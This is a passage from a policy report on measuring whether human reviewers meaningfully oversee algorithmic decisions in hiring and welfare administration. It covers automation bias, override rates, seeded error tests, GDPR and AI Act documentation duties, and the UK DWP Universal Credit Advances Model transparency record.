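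A warning about automation bias may only shift the threshold. Better evidence, such as access to the full CV, can increase sensitivity and so reduce both kinds of mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly asks whether the people monitoring a system can detect the relevant cues, and notes that poor attention, motivation or training may stop them from doing so.

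*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that accuracy alone can miss a change in how people judge. In the experiment, 290 participants decided whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their decision threshold, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but the same shift in threshold.

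In that experiment, a "hit" meant finding a theme, not catching a mistake by the AI, so the results don't measure oversight directly. They do show that a tool can change which mistakes people make while the total stays about the same. With such a tool, a benefits office could miss less fraud but refuse more honest claimants.

The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally widely for right and wrong outputs. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) states this assumption, but an office would struggle to check it. Any uncertainty in the catch rate also makes d′ uncertain. If the 60% comes from 30 seeded errors, d′ could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.0, even if the employer knows the false-override rate exactly.

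### How the measures fail

An organisation worried about low override rates may set a minimum. If it requires managers to override 5% of scores, a manager with 1,000 cases needs 50 overrides. The easiest way to get them is to make changes that affect nobody, such as moving an applicant from red to amber and then rejecting them anyway. The organisation can prevent this by counting only changes that alter what happens to the person, but the manager may then choose 50 cases almost at random. If 10% of the scores are wrong, about five of those overrides correct an error and about 45 create one, so wrong decisions rise from 100 to about 140.

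The law could have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on automation bias alone may encourage providers to design systems that lead reviewers to overcorrect. The paper accepts that this may fit the purpose of oversight, which is to reduce the risks that AI creates. But if a manager overrides an applicant's correct green score, the applicant is no better off than if the model had made the mistake.

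Seeded cases stop working once staff can recognise them. A fake applicant may have no earlier emails, a reference number from the wrong series, or the same hobbies as last month's fake applicant. Immediate feedback, which is part of the airport system, helps people learn but also reveals which cases were fake. The employer can compare the catch rate on seeded errors with the rate on real errors found in second readings. If managers catch 90% of the seeded errors and 40% of the real ones, the seeded ones are either recognisable or too easy.

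Many decisions have no agreed right answer. Two good managers can disagree about whether an applicant would suit a team, and more readings won't settle it. For these decisions, seeded cases can cover only factual errors, such as a misread date or a missing licence. Langer and colleagues point out that people also can't detect unfair outputs until someone has chosen a standard of fairness. If a model invites 30% of men and 20% of women, the gap itself is an error under one standard. Another standard requires only that equally qualified men and women get the same score, so a reviewer can meet it and still fail the first.

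The employer can still measure the score's influence without knowing the right answers, as the university admissions experiment did. It could also write down the criteria for a good decision and check whether managers applied them. Neither method shows that the decisions were right, and the employer shouldn't report the results as if it did.

Monitoring can put pressure on reviewers. According to the EDPS, some local managers in the Polish employment services discouraged or banned changes to jobseekers' categories because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers still had formal authority to make those changes. An employer that publishes each manager's override rate could similarly discourage overrides without banning them, since managers would not want to stand out.

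Reporting results for the whole team reduces this pressure and, with small samples, is the only honest way to report them. But it doesn't deal with a manager who really is careless. The ICO recommends having a process to re-review, and if necessary reverse, the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer. The employer can use this process when a manager's files, not just their numbers, show a problem. Detailed logs of how long each manager looks at each file are personal data about that manager, so the employer needs a lawful reason to keep them and a date for deleting them.

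### Where the evidence is filed

Under the GDPR, an organisation must complete a data protection impact assessment before it starts any data processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, the risks and the measures against them. It is usually the first written description of how the human review should work, but at that stage it can contain only predictions and promises. The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish the assessment, but regulators can demand to see it.

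Outsiders may find it hard to get this documentation. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that it took a year of freedom of information requests to get some information about the Home Office's IPIC tool. The organisation's later complaint to the regulator includes a redacted impact assessment and the training manuals. Most of what the public knows about IPIC's buttons and forms comes from those manuals, which show what users see on screen more than they set out policy.

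An impact assessment can also identify a problem without measuring it. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the UK's benefits system, has a tool that matches medical information in claims for a sickness benefit. According to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, the department accepts in its own risk assessment that staff might simply follow the tool's suggestion, which would make their decisions less meaningful. The department would need logs or tests to find out whether they do.

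Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance tools must carry out before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight, and they must notify the market surveillance authority. This duty doesn't cover most private employers, so the invented employer wouldn't have to write an assessment.

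The Act's automatic logs cover the period after the system goes into use, but they may record little about the reviewer. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events that help people trace how it is working. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and these include the identity of the people who verified a match. A hiring tool could satisfy Article 12 with a log of its own scores. The employer should therefore require the vendor by contract to log also when a manager opened each application, when the colour appeared, and what the manager decided before and after.

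Outside auditors can see more than the public and have less reason than the organisation to judge it generously. The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover the reviewers as well as the software, including how much reviewers depend on the software's outputs, when those outputs appear, and whether the workplace encourages people to question them. It also describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux that organisations rotate supervisors so that they don't grow too close to the people they supervise. Laux also proposes that organisations publish the results of tests of human oversight, which few do.

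### What one transparency record proves

The UK has gone further than most countries in publishing descriptions of government algorithms. Central government departments must complete a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, and the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports 125 published records. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), suggests about 150 words on how the tool fits into decisions and how people oversee it. In its fictional example, a council that uses a tool to allocate school places counts how many of the tool's decisions staff override and how many appeals succeed.

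DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record from December 2025, is a good test of what such an entry can establish. New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent, and high-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or refuses the advance. According to the record, a human always makes the decision.

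The employee gets no risk rating and doesn't know that the model selected the case. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group. If the system works this way, the design is strong, but the record doesn't include the control group's share of the queue, so it is unclear how well the design hides the model's assessment. An employee who knows that most cases in the queue are suspicious has reason to suspect each one.

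The rest of the entry gives very little evidence that the arrangement works. Under "required training", DWP wrote "N/A". It withheld the frequency and scale of use under an exemption in the freedom of information law. The entry contains no review times, no test results, and no figure for how often employees approve a request that the model flagged. DWP is reasonably concerned that fraudsters could exploit technical details, but the official guidance says that information about how a tool fits into the wider decision may still be safe to release. The approval rate seems to be information of that kind, although it might be slightly useful to a fraudster.

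DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), provides better evidence. It doesn't give the refusal rate either, but it compares rates between groups. Employees refused flagged requests from couples 0.24 times as often as flagged requests from single people. The rate for single people can't be higher than 100%, so the rate for couples can't be higher than about 24%. Employees must therefore have approved at least three quarters of the flagged requests from couples.

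The same reasoning works for age. Employees refused flagged requests from people aged 25 to 34 at 1.22 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, so the rate for those aged 35 to 44 can't be above 82%. The rate for people aged 55 to 65 was 0.58 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, or at most 48%, so employees approved more than half of the oldest group's flagged requests. These approvals are good evidence that employees don't refuse everything in the queue, though they aren't strictly overrides, because the employees never saw a score.

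It is harder to tell whether the decisions were right. DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times better at finding fraud than a random sample, but DWP counts a flagged request as fraudulent when an employee refuses it. The model also learned from the outcomes of past requests. If employees have tended to refuse honest people with unusual living arrangements, the model may have learned to flag such people, and DWP would count each new refusal as fraud that the model and the employee had correctly identified.

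The description of the random sample is also ambiguous. DWP says it combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample were high-risk, the model could never do more than twice as well as the sample, so the phrase presumably means DWP draws the same fraction of each group. An outside statistician with access to the data could quickly settle this.

Few outsiders have that access. The assessment found that the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, although employees then refused both groups at about the same rate. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in the UK after Brexit, asked whether the model uses nationality as a risk factor. The IMA (2026) reports that DWP showed it classified information during discussions and a visit, and that this assured it the model does not.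 The IMA could publish only that general assurance. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier fairness analysis, from February 2024, became public because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information rules.

The government has begun to evaluate the records. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, a March 2026 evaluation looked at whether they increase public understanding and trust. That is worth knowing, but people could understand and trust a record even if nobody carries out the review it describes.

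### Standards on human oversight

Technical standards could make such evidence easier to compare. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The relevant standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were still drafting it during 2025.

The international bodies ISO and IEC were also preparing guidance on human oversight in 2025, ISO/IEC 42105. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023 and sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An organisation that meets it can get a certificate, which is useful for showing that an auditor was satisfied with its management processes but doesn't give any reviewer's catch rate.

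A standard could reasonably require every system to log when a reviewer opened a case and when the score appeared. A minimum catch rate would be harder to standardise, because the right figure depends on how often the model is wrong, how hard its errors are to see, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* makes the related point that measures fixed in advance for every use of AI could miss important features of a particular workplace. The research is also young, and Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe the results of a seminar on human oversight as a roadmap for further work. For now, an organisation has to choose its own thresholds and explain them to its auditors.
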